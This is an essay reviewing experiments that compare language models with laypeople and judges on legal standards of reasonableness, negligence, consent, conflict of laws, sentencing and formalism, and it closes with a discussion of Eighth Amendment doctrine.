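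The models reproduced this odd combination. They rated the lie about the points as more important (6.41 to 5.00) and also gave that version the higher score for consent (2.42 to 2.08). Seven of the eight models showed each effect. But the gap in consent was only a third as large as the human one, and the models' consent scores were very low in both versions. Arbel guesses that safety training has made the models cautious about consent in general.

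The last trial was about a contract in which a company promises a customer that there is no fee, but he later finds a $2.99 charge on every payment, authorised only in the small print. In the original survey, people thought a court would probably enforce the charge, were less sure that the customer had agreed to it, and rated its fairness lowest. All eight models ranked enforceability, consent and fairness in the same order.

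Legally trained respondents had also given that order, so it doesn't show which group's views the models share. Arbel therefore treated each set of three average ratings as a point in space and measured each model's distance from the laypeople and from the legally trained respondents. Five models were closer to the laypeople, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the legally trained respondents. This is weak evidence of a lay outlook, because if each model were equally likely to be closer to either group, five or more of the eight would be closer to the laypeople 36% of the time.

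### The right order but the wrong size

Arbel counted the negligence and consent experiments as successful if the models' answers moved in the same direction as people's. That is a fair test of whether a model responds to a factor, but not of whether it gives the factor as much weight as people do, and a verdict depends on that weight.

Suppose a case scores 9 on Jaeger's scale when the precaution was expensive, just short of a finding of negligence. If the precaution had been cheap, people's average score would rise by 1.1 to about 10, still short of negligence. The models' score would rise by 4.41 to more than 13, which is a finding of negligence. People and models would therefore reach opposite results, even though custom affects both sets of scores more than cost does.

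With personas, the models roughly doubled the effect that custom has on people's judgements but quadrupled the effect of cost, so they were not simply using more of the scale than people do. That would have exaggerated both effects by the same factor, and anyone could correct for it. Arbel suggests, perhaps rightly, that people may care about cost more than Jaeger's small sample could show. Even so, the models probably give cost too much weight, because their effect of 4.41 is far above the 95% confidence interval for the human effect, which runs from −0.35 to 2.56.

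There is also no obvious way to choose a better-calibrated model in advance. Mistral Medium's judgements were closest to people's on negligence, but Grok-4-Fast's were closest on consent. Giving the models personas brought their judgements closer to people's on cost but moved them further away on custom. Running more sessions doesn't help either, because it only measures more precisely how the same few models tend to answer. The models also share much of their training data, so agreement among seven of them is weaker evidence than agreement among seven people judging independently.

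Somebody therefore has to survey people to get the effect sizes right, which is the expense that simulation was supposed to save. Arbel accepts most of this. He thinks simulated respondents are better at showing what tends to matter than how much it matters. A lawyer for the customer who slipped on the oil could use them to decide whether to stress that other stores inspect their aisles every ten minutes or that inspections are cheap, but she shouldn't use them to decide how much to pay an expert witness to prove the point.

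### Comparing amounts

In September 2026, Patel and colleagues at Duke University reported the answers of 500 people and 26 language models to 25 questions that asked for amounts instead of ratings. Thirteen of the questions came from Tobia's survey. The new ones included how long a police traffic stop should take and how many hours a 12-year-old can be left at home alone. The researchers asked about half the people for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount, but asked the models only for the reasonable amount. They gave the models no personas and no facts about any particular case, and told them not to provide "any reasoning or thinking", just a number.

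The researchers then compared the models' answers with people's reasonable amounts, using three statistical tests:

- The Brown–Forsythe test compares the spread of the answers, by measuring how far each group's answers lie from that group's own median. The spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for the amount at which the share of people who answered that much or less differs most from the share of model answers that did. The distributions differed significantly on 23 questions.
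- The Brunner–Munzel test estimates the chance that a model answer picked at random is higher than a human answer picked at random, counting a tie as half. A result of 0.5 means that neither group tends to go higher. The models were significantly higher or lower on 19 questions.

A statistically significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small. Most questions had more than 220 human answers and about 500 model answers, so even modest differences counted as significant. The largest gap between human and model answers in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was at least 50 percentage points on only four questions. On most of the others, most model answers fell within the range of human answers. No test found a significant difference for construction delays or for the number of inappropriate comments a co-worker may make before somebody reports him.

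On the question of how much notice from a landlord is reasonable, the models matched people's typical answer but not the variety of their answers. Nearly all the model answers were 24 hours. The largest gap between the distributions was 44 percentage points, and a random model answer had a 0.32 chance of being higher than a random human one, counting ties as half. If we treat every model answer as exactly 24 hours, these figures imply that about 8% of people gave a shorter time, 48% gave 24 hours and 44% gave a longer time. The median answer was therefore 24 hours for both people and models. But a jury of twelve drawn from these people would include about five who wanted more than 24 hours, whereas a jury of simulated respondents would probably be unanimous.

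The results for immigrant detention were quite different. When asked how many days the government can hold an immigrant to remove them from the country, people gave a median of 10 days and the models gave a median of 90. A random model answer had a 94% chance of being higher than a random human one, and the largest gap between the distributions was 78 percentage points. Patel and colleagues write that no model median was "wildly divergent" from the human one, but that is hard to accept here because the models' median was nine times the human median.

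The models may have been recalling the law. Federal immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove somebody after a final order, a period that few survey respondents are likely to know. The researchers asked both the models and the respondents for a "legally reasonable" quantity, which could mean what the law allows or what it would be fair for the law to allow. The models may have used the first meaning while most people used the second. Something similar may have happened with landlord's notice, since statutes in some American states set or presume a period of 24 hours.

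### One answer where people give many

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models sometimes treat a standard as if it were a rule. Besides the 24 hours' notice, the models' answers clustered around 5% as the share of profits a car maker should spend on extra safety features, $50 as the price of a demonstration permit, and 12 months as how long an employer can stop a former employee from working for competitors.

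The researchers measured this clustering by the median distance between each answer and its group's median. For permit prices, that distance was $75 among people and zero among the models. Across the 22 questions for which they list this figure, the models' answers were closer together on 13, people's were closer together on five, and the two groups tied on four. One of the five was detention, where the median distance was 60 days for the models and 8 for people.

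People's answers vary for reasons that matter to a court. A tenant who works nights, or whose last landlord used to let himself in, may well want two days' notice. When one model answers the same question repeatedly, its answers vary only by chance. Increasing the randomness would spread the answers out, but the added variation would not come from anyone's experience. Assigning the model personas may work better, and Arbel did so partly for that reason, but Patel and colleagues did not try it.

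The design probably made the answers more uniform than they would be in practice, because a standard such as reasonable notice depends on the circumstances and the question supplied none. If the question had mentioned water coming through the ceiling, a model's answer might well have been one hour. The researchers kept the questions bare because earlier surveys had done so, ordinary users often ask chatbots questions like these, and single numbers are easy to compare. Unlike many current models, the 26 tested could not work through the question before answering, and none is newer than 2025. How much the answers change with the wording of the question is a separate problem.

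Duke University's summary of the study, *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (Duke Today, 2026), suggests that chatbots can mimic human reasoning surprisingly well. The experiment measured only the final numbers, so it can't support a claim about reasoning. In the same summary, Buccafusco, the lawyer on the team, describes the study as the beginning of research that will track how AI behaves as it changes.

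### Whose idea of reasonable?

Patel and colleagues also noticed that the models seemed to favour governments and companies. These are the median answers that gave that impression, except those on how long the police may track a suspect by GPS without a warrant, where the models' median was twice as long as people's.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
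| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Length of a ban on working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

The pattern is less consistent than the table suggests. On other questions in the same survey, the models tended to accept lower fees for a demonstration permit, smaller additions to a builder's bill, and fewer data breaches at a technology company than people did. The researchers did not write the questions to detect favouritism, and they call several of the other answers ambiguous. Some of the differences might also come from the models' information about normal legal or industry practice. If so, their answers lean towards existing practice, which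 often suits governments and employers. The difference between this and favouritism might not matter much to a tenant or a detainee, but it would matter to a model developer, because the remedy is different.

To see whose answers the models resembled, the researchers rescaled every question to run from 0 to 1 and treated each group's 25 answers as a list of coordinates. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the models' list m and each human group's list h:

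(m · h) / (|m| |h|),

where the top multiplies the two answers to each question and adds up the results, and the bottom divides by the lengths of the two lists. A score of 1 means that the lists have the same proportions. The models averaged 0.702 with white respondents and 0.686 with others, 0.706 with people aged 45 or over and 0.691 with younger people, and 0.706 with graduates and 0.687 with people who had less education. For men and women the scores were 0.702 and 0.695.

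All four differences are statistically significant but very small. Their significance also depends on the number of simulated draws from the survey answers, which ran to thousands and which a researcher can always increase. The human groups hardly disagreed with each other. On individual questions, only three differences between them were significant: graduates gave higher attorney's fees than non-graduates, and men gave higher interest rates and higher permit prices than women. On attorney's fees, every family of models came closer to the graduates.

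So the survey gives little more than some reason to suspect that the models reflect the views of older, white, male and educated people slightly better than other people's. It is also a poor test of the cases that most worry legal scholars. They expect men and women to differ over whether a mistake about sexual consent was reasonable, and black and white Americans to differ over whether a police stop was reasonable. The survey asked about traffic stops, but only how many minutes they should take.

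### Common practice and reasonable care

A future model that matched the surveys perfectly, in size and spread as well as direction, would estimate public opinion well. Whether it could also apply the standard of reasonable care depends on how far the standard follows public opinion.

In some areas of law, the standard of reasonableness closely follows what ordinary people think. Arbel's main example is a lawsuit by a man who tried to claim a fighter jet that a Pepsi television advertisement had offered for seven million reward points. The judge, Kimba Wood, dismissed his case because no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement as an offer. That is largely a claim about what viewers would think. Arbel proposes that judges in such cases check their intuition against viewers simulated by a language model, much as they look up words in a dictionary, and disclose the model and the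 prompts so that both sides can challenge them. But the advertisement was aimed at teenagers, and Arbel warns that simulations become less reliable as the group becomes more specific. His trials did not test whether models can answer as teenagers do.

Negligence depends only partly on what people do or think. In 1903 Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", but that reasonable prudence sets the standard, whether or not people usually meet it. Learned Hand applied the same principle in *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugs that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather reports. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Hand held the owner liable. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that common prudence is strictly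 "never its measure", and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Jaeger's experiment included cases like that of the radios, a cheap precaution that few people took. His jurors did not treat custom as conclusive, since 49% of them found negligence even when only 10% of others would have taken the precaution. But they were much readier to blame a company for leaving out an expensive precaution that nearly everybody takes than for leaving out a cheap one that hardly anybody takes. The difference was about 3.9 points for people and 4.8 for the models. On this evidence, a court that relied on simulated jurors would be even more inclined than one with real jurors to excuse a trade that has failed to adopt a cheap precaution.

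A model that copied people's judgements faithfully would also copy their mistakes. Tobia and colleagues describe an experiment in which mock jurors judged a therapist's assessment of how dangerous a patient was. The therapist did the same thing in both versions of the case, but 24% of jurors who learned that the patient had later become violent found the therapist negligent, compared with 6% of those who learned that he had not. Some psychologists defend such reactions because blaming people for bad results may teach them to be careful, but most of the literature calls them a bias. If they are a bias, a model that reproduced them would predict jury verdicts very well but judge negligence badly.

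Survey respondents also reach their answers differently from jurors. Patel and colleagues' respondents spent an average of six minutes and 41 seconds on the whole questionnaire, or about 16 seconds a question. Jurors hear witnesses and lawyers, sometimes for weeks, and then have to persuade each other.

Lay opinion is still relevant to negligence. The law gives the decision to jurors partly to obtain the community's view of how people should behave, and custom is often good evidence of which precautions are practical. In a survey of more than 600 American law professors, 84% said that what is customary should inform judgements of reasonableness, 70% said that what is good or fair should, and only 40% said that what is efficient should. Arbel puts negligence in a mixed category, in which simulated respondents can supply evidence about opinion but a person has to decide what follows from it.

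In the cleaning robot case, a simulation might show that most people would excuse the store if hardly any other stores had fitted their robots with oil sensors. The customer's lawyer could accept that and still argue, as in *T.J. Hooper*, that all the stores should have fitted them.

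## Do language models decide under standards as judges do?

Survey respondents can say what seems reasonable to them without reading any law, but a judge has to read the statute, the precedents and both sides' arguments, and then defend her decision in writing. A few researchers have persuaded judges to decide mock cases under controlled conditions, and others have since given the same case materials to language models.

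### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real one at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supported an army that killed civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

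The researchers varied the precedent and the general's character. Half the judges received an earlier decision that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and the rest received one that required it, which counted against the conviction. Neither decision strictly bound the judges. The general was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped to run a reconciliation commission, or an unrepentant Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the general's character.

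Spamann and Kloehn later gave the case to 91 law students. Posner and Saran then gave each of the four versions 25 times to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the between-group differences that Posner and Saran report.

| Precedent | General | 31 judges | 91 students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
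| Supports conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Against conviction | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Against conviction | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Overall, the judges upheld 93% of the unsympathetic general's convictions and 56% of the sympathetic one's. They upheld the conviction more often when precedent pointed to reversal, but that is probably noise, because only about eight judges decided each version. The students and GPT-4o responded to the precedent and showed no significant effect of sympathy.

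GPT-4o did not follow precedent strictly, though. It upheld the conviction in 38 of the 50 runs in which the precedent pointed to reversal. The precedent changed the model's rate of upholding the conviction by 22 percentage points and the students' rate by about 32. Posner and Saran suggest that the model leans towards upholding convictions because appeal courts usually uphold them.

All three groups also wrote a paragraph of reasons. Precedent appeared in 99% of GPT-4o's paragraphs, 61% of the judges' and 63% of the students'. Policy, meaning the effect of the decision on future behaviour, appeared in 63% of the students' paragraphs and none of GPT-4o's. No group mentioned sympathy, although the judges' votes depended on it. Three judges wrote reasons for upholding the conviction and then voted to reverse it.

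The case has limited bearing on standards because it raised a disputed question of law, whether a crime includes a particular element, and nobody had to judge whether the general's conduct was reasonable or cruel. It does test whether a model lets a party's character affect its decision, which matters under a vague standard because the judge has more room to favour someone.

### Attempts to make the model less formalist

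Posner and Saran tried several ways of making GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they asked how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned the general's remorse but dismissed it as irrelevant. Oddly, its decisions also stopped depending on the precedent.

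They then gave GPT-4o Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 story in which five fictional judges with different philosophies decide whether trapped cavers who ate a companion are guilty of murder. The model predicted that two of the five would reverse the sympathetic general's conviction and that one would be unable to decide. Yet when the researchers told it to adopt each philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. When told to be a realist, it gave policy reasons for the outcome that precedent supported.

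GPT-4o showed a sympathy effect after only one change, when it was asked as a legal scholar whether the trial court had been correct. Its answers then depended on the general's character, and even more on the precedent. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards judicial behaviour, but by their own description the model agreed with the conviction more often when the general was sympathetic, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

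They also repeated the original test on GPT-4o at two other randomness settings, and on six newer models from OpenAI, Google and Meta at two settings each. Twelve of these fourteen repeats were closer to the students' results than to the judges', but some were far from both. At one setting, Gemini 3 Pro's rates differed from the judges' by an average of 60 percentage points and from the students' by 33.

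Llama 4 Scout was more lenient to the sympathetic general at both settings, and GPT-4.1 at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher to him at one setting. Posner and Saran suggest GPT-4o may have missed the subtle signs of character because it read summaries of the longest documents, whereas these newer models read everything. That explanation doesn't fit their own account of the experiment, because the details about character were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

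### Eight versions of a car accident

A second experiment compared a rule with a standard directly. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed the damages for a car accident. A passenger was severely injured while a friend was driving, and a court had valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law allowed her the whole sum. Kansas law then capped such damages at $250,000.

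The judge sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard that the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case applies, and the researchers took that to be the state where both friends lived when the accident happened. They also varied which state was which, and made either the passenger or the driver more sympathetic through details such as whether someone worked as a paramedic or dealt drugs.

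In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) had GPT-5 decide each of the eight versions 25 times. It gave the answer scored as correct in all 200 runs. The judges gave that answer 32 times out of 61, or 52%.

| Court | Accident | Friends' home state | Sympathetic party | Answer scored as correct | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Passenger | Kansas | 1 of 3 |
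| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Driver | Kansas | 2 of 2 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Passenger | Nebraska | 4 of 4 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Driver | Nebraska | 3 of 4 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Passenger | Nebraska | 7 of 13 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Driver | Nebraska | 9 of 12 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Passenger | Kansas | 2 of 11 |
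| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Driver | Kansas | 4 of 12 |

Under the rule, 10 of 13 judges (77%) gave the expected answer, compared with 22 of 48 (46%) under the standard. Posner and Saran do not count this 31-point difference as statistically significant because so few judges decided under the rule. Klerman and Spamann (2021) reported "stronger evidence that rules constrain more than standards" in a draft of their paper, but in the published version they claim weak evidence at best. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 showed a significant sympathy effect.

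GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the expected answer in every run, but other models' results varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, o4-mini in 79% and Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 gave it in only 50%, slightly below the judges' rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick followed the rule more reliably than the standard, as the judges seemed to.

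GPT-5's training data may have included the experiment, so Posner and Saran showed the model the materials and asked where they came from. It could not identify the source, and more than once it wrongly credited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Telling the model it was in an experiment did not change its decisions.

### Form, content and the damages cap

Both pairs of researchers acknowledge that the experiment has a confound. Wyoming's law is a rule that favours the place of the accident, while South Dakota's is a standard that favours the friends' home state, so the two laws differ in content as well as form. A judge who thinks the place of the accident should always decide would seem to follow the law in Wyoming and disobey it in South Dakota, whatever she thought about standards.

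GPT-4.1 followed the standard in every run and the rule in none. This is more likely because it always chose the friends' home state, whichever law the court had to apply, than because standards constrain it perfectly and rules not at all.

Dislike of the cap may also have influenced the judges. Only 31% applied Kansas law, although it was the expected answer in 46% of their cases. Under the standard, 16 of 25 judges gave the expected answer when it meant full compensation, but only 6 of 23 did when it meant the cap. A preference for the place of the accident would not produce that difference.

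Posner and Saran distinguish this dislike from sympathy. A judge can think even an unpleasant victim should receive full compensation, and supreme courts in fourteen states have struck down caps on damages of this kind. Two of the Wyoming judges openly avoided the cap by invoking a public-policy exception to the rule, whereas the South Dakota standard let judges avoid it without saying so.

GPT-5 applied the cap exactly as often as the expected answers required, but some other models seemed to avoid it. GPT-4o departed from the expected answer only under the standard, and only when that answer was Kansas. In 7 of those 21 decisions, it cited Nebraska's lack of a cap as one reason. None of the 17 judges who reached the same result mentioned the cap.

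### When is a departure an error?

Under Wyoming's rule, a judge's mistakes are fairly clear. South Dakota's standard comes from the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, an influential summary of American law. The standard requires courts to consider where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it took place, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. An official comment adds that when both parties live in the same state, that state is "likely to be the state with the most significant relationship".

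The word "likely" allows exceptions. One judge chose Kansas law although both friends lived in Nebraska, because the accident, the car rental and the passenger's treatment were all in Kansas. The experiment scores this choice as an error. Posner and Saran are not sure it was one, since the materials allow a court to depart from the home state's law for various reasons, even its view of which state has the better law.

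Not every departure was an exercise of discretion. The law looks at where the friends lived when the accident happened, but the driver moved away afterwards, and many judges wrote that the friends lived in different states. Of the 26 judges who departed from the expected answer under the standard, 14 made this mistake. If we count the other 12 decisions as legitimate, the judges' success rate under the standard rises from 46% to 71%. It cannot reasonably go much higher, because a judge who misreads the test is not using the discretion it gives her.

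Where the standard allows two answers, the model's perfect score shows that it consistently chose one, but not that the other was wrong. In the two leading South Dakota cases, the court applied the law of the parties' shared home state, and Klerman and Spamann thought that this part of the standard had "morphed into a rule". GPT-5 may therefore have succeeded by following a standard that precedent had already made fairly rigid. A jury deciding how long oil may stay on a shop floor has much less guidance.

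### Law or justice

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the conflict between legal rules and fairness. In six experiments using short case descriptions, they collected about 50,000 decisions from people and from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The people included members of the public and legal professionals, some of them judges.

People balanced law and justice, but the models did not. When instructed to follow the law, they largely left justice out of both their decisions and their reasons, and when instructed to decide on the basis of justice, they did not apply the legal rules.

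Suppose a litigant files an appeal one day after a thirty-day deadline because a court clerk gave her the wrong date. A model that behaved this way would reject the appeal under the first instruction and hear it under the second. A person given either instruction would be more likely to consider both how strict the deadline is and whose fault the delay was.

Katz and Zamir found that asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models' decisions. Telling the models to consider sympathy for the litigants, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained far more rigid than people.

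The results suggest that these models can use ideas of fairness but do not readily combine them with law. This would be a serious weakness under a standard such as unconscionability, where a court has to respect the parties' bargain and also ask whether it is too unfair to enforce. But setting a rule against justice does not quite test how a model applies such a standard. If the law itself allows late appeals "where fairness requires", a model that follows the law has to consider fairness, and it might apply that exception sensibly even if it is rigid about the deadline.

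Related work by Katz makes it less likely that the instructions alone explain the formalism. In experiments on contracts, people sometimes gave up their rights or shared a loss when the other party was in real hardship. According to Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as morally right as well as legally correct. Its idea of fairness was rather formalist, at least between parties to a contract.

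### Closer to the average judge

Judges have wide discretion in sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study from the University of Haifa, compared the sentences chosen by 123 retired judges and by versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The researchers tried prompts with and without sample cases, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, and every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

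The researchers accept that nobody knows the correct sentence. They call the average a conservative benchmark and argue that a model which beats the judges on it is closer to "any plausible ground truth". That is true of a model whose answer is exactly the average. If M is the average of n judges' sentences x₁ to xₙ, and T is the right sentence, then

|M − T| ≤ (|x₁ − T| + … + |xₙ − T|)/n.

The average of the judges' sentences is at least as close to the right sentence as the judges typically are, whatever the right sentence is. But an answer that is only near the average may not be.

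Suppose five judges give sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always gives 6 years differs from it by only 2, so it scores better than the judges when measured by distance from their average. But if the right sentence is 10 years, the model is off by 4 years, while the judges are off by an average of only 2.8. A model can also do well on this measure by giving the same middling sentence every time.

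The average of judges' sentences may itself be biased. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, studied more than six hundred trial judges in three countries. Judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years, and the order in which they heard cases also affected their sentences. Averaging removes mistakes that differ from judge to judge but not a tendency that most judges share, so a form that asks for months could lower the average that is treated as correct.

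The models' consistency has some value whatever the right sentence is, because it seems unfair for two people to serve very different terms for the same crime only because they had different judges. But part of the variation among judges comes from disagreement about what punishment is for. A court system that gave every case to one model would settle that disagreement without debate.

### Tests of newer models

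The newest model in Posner and Saran's experiments is Gemini 3 Pro. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on concluded criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote up three decisions: the court's actual decision, a rigid one that applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and an ungrounded one that relied on legal grounds the record did not support.

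The models received descriptions of the evidence and background, statutes and precedents, and some could also process the recordings. Tu and colleagues then compared the type of penalty and the length of the sentence to find which of the three decisions each model's outcome was closest to. These are the results for the 128 cases in the final test.

| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid version | Closest to the ungrounded version |
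|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

Tu and colleagues conclude that the four commercial models in the top rows tend to err towards the rigid version, while the other three, whose weights anyone can download, tend to err towards unsupported grounds. The evidence for the commercial models' tendency comes from few cases, however. GPT-5.6 missed eight times, seven of them in the rigid direction, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's twelve misses split seven to five.

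None of the better models chose the rigid outcome more often than DeepSeek did, and three chose it less often. They made few mistakes of the other kind, so rigid decisions form a larger share of their mistakes than of DeepSeek's.

This is the best evidence so far that recent models can take account of circumstances that the law requires courts to weigh, such as how blameworthy the offender was and how much harm he did. It isn't conclusive, because the cases were public and some of the outcomes may have been in a model's training data, although the researchers changed the participants' names. The measure also compares only outcomes, not the reasons for them.

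People's characters can also affect how models judge them. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, for the virtuous victim effect, a tendency to see people as morally better because someone has wronged them. The effect was larger in the models than in people. The halo effect, in which one good quality improves the impression of everything else about a person, was slightly smaller in the models than in people, and much smaller when the quality was an impressive credential.

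### Why are the models so formalist?

Posner and Saran's main explanation is the training data. Judges write opinions as if the law alone had settled the case, and civics textbooks describe judging the same way. Posner calls this the "official story", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. A model trained on such text learns how judges justify their decisions but may not learn what influenced them. The war crimes appeal partly supports this explanation, since the judges evidently responded to the general's character but never mentioned it. For the same reason, Posner and Saran doubt that extra training on published opinions would make a model decide more like the judges.

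But exposure to judicial opinions does not explain why models differ so much. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout were presumably trained on plenty of opinions too, and they followed the law no better than the judges in the car accident case. GPT-5 may have done better partly because it read the case papers more accurately. When GPT-4o wrongly chose Nebraska, it looked at where the friends lived after the accident in 12 of its 21 decisions, much as the judges had. A model that reads the papers more accurately will avoid that mistake and so look more formalist, however it weighs law and justice.

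Safety training is another possible cause. Developers train models to respect the law and avoid prejudice, which might make them less likely to favour a likeable defendant. When Posner and Saran asked GPT to decide a case unethically, it lectured them before complying. But they did not compare a model before and after safety training, so they cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of the text the model first learned from.

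Instructions also matter. Katz and Zamir's models switched from law to justice when told to, and GPT-4o became sensitive to the general's character only when it played a scholar instead of a judge. A model in the role of a judge may take a request to decide a case as a request to apply the formal law. The failed attempts to turn GPT-4o into a realist show that asking for a different philosophy doesn't easily change this, though those attempts took little effort and involved only one older model.

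### More lawful, or less wise?

On one reading, these results show that models follow the law more closely than judges do. No law makes a general less guilty for speaking politely about the tribunal afterwards, and a driver could fairly complain if the damages he owes depend on whether the judge noticed when he moved house.

Posner and Saran discuss a study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that supports this reading. New York judges were supposed to decide bail by considering only whether the defendant would return to court. A statistical model predicted this better than the judges did, and using it could have reduced the number of people jailed by 41.9% with no increase in crime. As Posner and Saran reply, few legal questions depend on a single quantity that can be measured this way.

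They think the models lack a quality of good judges, who sometimes depart from the formal law to avoid an unjust or absurd result. Such departures may help the law to develop and to keep public support. They cite the students as proof, because the students also followed precedent and ignored sympathy. If that made GPT-4o a better judge than the professionals, it would make the students better judges too, and hardly anyone believes that.

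That argument proves less than they claim. The students may have handled one narrow legal question better than busy judges who could spare less than an hour, and still be unfit to run a trial or calm a frightened witness. Experience also doesn't make every departure from the law wise. Showing that the judges were right to treat the remorseful general more leniently would require explaining why his remorse bore on his guilt. Remorse might suggest that he never intended the crimes, but none of the judges gave that reason.

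The damages cap is a better example for the critics of formalism. Whether it is fair to leave a badly injured passenger with a third of her damages is a serious moral question, and South Dakota's standard arguably lets a court consider it. A judge who considered it could be applying the standard properly, while a model that left it out could be applying only part of the standard. In Wyoming, a judge who considered it would have to find an exception to the rule or admit that she was disobeying it.

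Neither reading fits all the evidence. Whether a model is right to ignore a consideration depends on whether the law excludes it or calls for it, and an overall rate of formalism does not separate these cases. Katz proposes judging models on their accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. For reasonable care, a test of sensitivity and bias could use the grocery spill and change one fact at a time. The model's decision should be affected if the store's only cleaner is busy clearing up broken glass, but not if the customer who slipped is a drug dealer instead of a paramedic.

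## What would a machine need in order to judge that a punishment is cruel and unusual?

The judges in the mock cases applied law that other people had made. The United States Supreme Court has more freedom, because its own decisions settle what "cruel and unusual punishments" means and it can overrule them. In *Stanford v. Kentucky* (1989), the Court let states execute people for murders they had committed at 16 or 17. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), it forbade such executions, although the wording of the Eighth Amendment had not changed.

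### How the Court decides

A prisoner can challenge a sentence by arguing either that people already considered the punishment cruel and unusual in 1791, which is hard to show for most modern sentences, or that it violates today's standards. The Court accepted long ago that those standards may change. In *Weems v. United States* (1910), quoted in an essay in The New York Review of Books, the Court said that the clause "may acquire wider meaning as public opinion becomes enlightened by humane justice". In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), about a soldier who lost his citizenship for desertion, four justices wrote that courts must interpret the clause by "evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society".

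In *Roper*, the Court applied that phrase by first looking for a national consensus on executing offenders under 18. It considered state laws, how rarely courts imposed the penalty where it was legal, and the direction in which the laws were changing. The justices then used their own judgement to decide whether death was out of proportion to the blame that such offenders deserve. They also noted that no other country still officially allowed the death penalty for these offenders, but treated this only as confirmation.

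Courts apply a separate test to challenges to a method of execution, such as a particular lethal injection. Under *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019), a prisoner must identify a feasible alternative that would significantly reduce a substantial risk of severe pain, and show that the state refused it without a legitimate reason. Much of this is a medical question, and a machine could help compare two drugs given good evidence about them. Somebody would still have to judge how large a reduction in pain is significant and which of the state's reasons are legitimate.

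### Which laws count?

A language model could quickly read fifty criminal codes and report which allow the execution of a 17-year-old. The Supreme Court justices mostly agreed about what the codes contained but disagreed about which states to count.

When *Stanford* was decided, 37 states had the death penalty. Of these, 15 exempted offenders who were 16 at the time of the crime, and 12 also exempted those who were 17. The dissenting justices wanted to count the states with no death penalty as well. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court, answered that this was like proving a consensus that betting on cockfights is inhumane by counting the states that ban all betting. In *Roper*, the majority did count the states without a death penalty.

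| | 1989 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| States with the death penalty | 37 | 38 |
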